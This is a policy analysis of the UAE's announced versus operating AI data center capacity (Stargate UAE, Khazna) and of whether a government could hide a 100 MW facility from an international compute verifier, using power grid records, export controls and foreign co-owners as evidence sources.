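The UAE has announced far more data center capacity than it operates. The UAE-US AI Campus, a site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi, is planned for 5 GW. The first 1 GW of the campus is called Stargate UAE. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The developer is Khazna Data Centers, which belongs to G42.

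| Capacity | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Khazna's existing UAE sites, about 300 MW | Operating |
| First part of Stargate UAE, 200 MW | Almost finished |
| Rest of Stargate UAE, 800 MW | No confirmed completion date |
| Rest of the campus, 4 GW | Planned, and likely to move to several sites |

The first 200 MW consists of two 100 MW buildings, each the size of the test load. By August, Khazna had enclosed both and was installing equipment, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described this part as almost finished in October. The later stages had no confirmed dates in October 2025, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*.

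Khazna's data centers, of which there are about 30, average roughly 10 MW each. A 100 MW building would stand out among them today, but much less once Khazna has built several of that size.

The Iran war has made the next stages harder to observe. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces published a map that claimed to show the Stargate site. Four people familiar with the project then told Reuters that the remaining capacity would probably go to sites across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings and, for military and other very sensitive data, sites inside mountains, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 told Reuters that work was going to plan and that it kept the details under review.

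Putting a data center underground hides the building but not all of its cooling equipment, because 100 MW of heat still has to escape. Having many legitimate secret sites is a greater problem for a verifier. If the UAE has ten protected data centers whose locations it won't confirm, an eleventh would attract less suspicion. In November, the UAE government's head of cyber security called data centers critical national infrastructure and wanted protection to extend to their substations and cable routes, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). A verifier would most want to put meters in those places.

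### Who supplies the power

TAQA and EWEC are building a 1 GW gas-fired station at Al Dhafra specifically to supply data centers. Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, is working with EWEC on 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, which together should provide a steady 1 GW from 2027. Stargate UAE can also draw on the rest of the grid, including Barakah.

The National does not mention a foreign co-owner at Al Dhafra. If there isn't one, fewer independent parties hold records for this station, which was built for data centers, than for Taweelah C. A data center connected on the station's side of the grid meter could use 100 MW that never reached EWEC. At Taweelah C, Sembcorp would notice this because the station would generate more than it sold.

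The UAE doesn't yet allow companies to sign power purchase agreements with generators, so OpenAI or Oracle can't buy directly from a station that Sembcorp partly owns. In Texas, they could buy directly from a generator. The UAE's rule keeps foreign generators from learning which data centers use their power.

The American companies that use Stargate UAE will have good records of their own computing halls, so they could contradict a false figure for those halls. The UAE couldn't easily replace these companies. But nobody would ask them to run the test load, and they would learn about a secret building next door only if it shared a substation or cooling system with their halls, or if their staff talked to its builders. G42, the developer, would be unlikely to tell them, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls it, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

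### Export records for the chips

The United States has another source of evidence because the UAE buys its most advanced chips from American companies. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, were each approved to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement doesn't list those requirements. If the department counted each processor as one chip, 35,000 would draw roughly 70 MW with cooling, about two-thirds of the test load.

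The United States has since relaxed its chip export rules for the UAE. From 10 July 2026, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American technology companies can receive advanced chips there without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government renews it or the two become American companies. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, also need no licence. The armed forces are a plausible owner of the test load.

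Exporters must still keep records of their shipments, and the Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE. But the new rule doesn't require recipients to report how much power the chips use, and it lists no addresses for G42 or Core42. The May 2025 agreement between the US and the UAE may add reporting duties. Without such duties, US officials might know that 50,000 chips had entered the country but not which building they were in.

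These records would be very useful if the United States were the verifier. China would have no right to see them, and it might suspect that the United States was helping to hide the site, in which case neither the export records nor the American operators would count as independent. China could instead ask ICBC, a Chinese state bank that lends to Taweelah C, for the reports the bank receives as a lender, but those would cover only the station's output.

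### How quickly outsiders could lose access

The host government could remove some sources much faster than others:

| Location and supply | Who would know about the 100 MW | Who could refuse the host government's order to lie | How quickly the government could cut them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, from the grid | Rosseti, system operator, ATS, retailer | Nobody reliably | No foreign company left to remove |
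| Abu Dhabi, from the grid | TAQA's network companies, EWEC | Nobody reliably | No foreign company to remove |
| Saudi Arabia, from the grid | Saudi Electricity Company, perhaps SPPC | Nobody reliably | No foreign company to remove |
| Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia, behind the meter of a station that foreigners help run | The station's owners | The foreign co-owner | Probably days |
| UAE, hidden inside an American company's declared site | The American company, Khazna, TAQA, EWEC | The American company, unless its own government ordered silence | Probably days |

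Russia replaced the directors of Unipro and Fortum's subsidiary within a day of the decree. A Gulf government could probably bar foreign engineers from a control room just as quickly. Banks in London and Singapore would keep the reports they had already received, so a verifier could compare later official figures with those in the reports.

Expelling foreign investors would hurt the Gulf states more than it hurt Russia. Most Western investors were already leaving Russia, whereas Abu Dhabi wants to expand its solar capacity to more than 35 GW by 2035 and still needs foreign partners and lenders. A verifier would also know where to look after a sudden expulsion.

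But a government that hid the test load among grid customers wouldn't have to expel anyone, because its foreign partners wouldn't know the data center existed.
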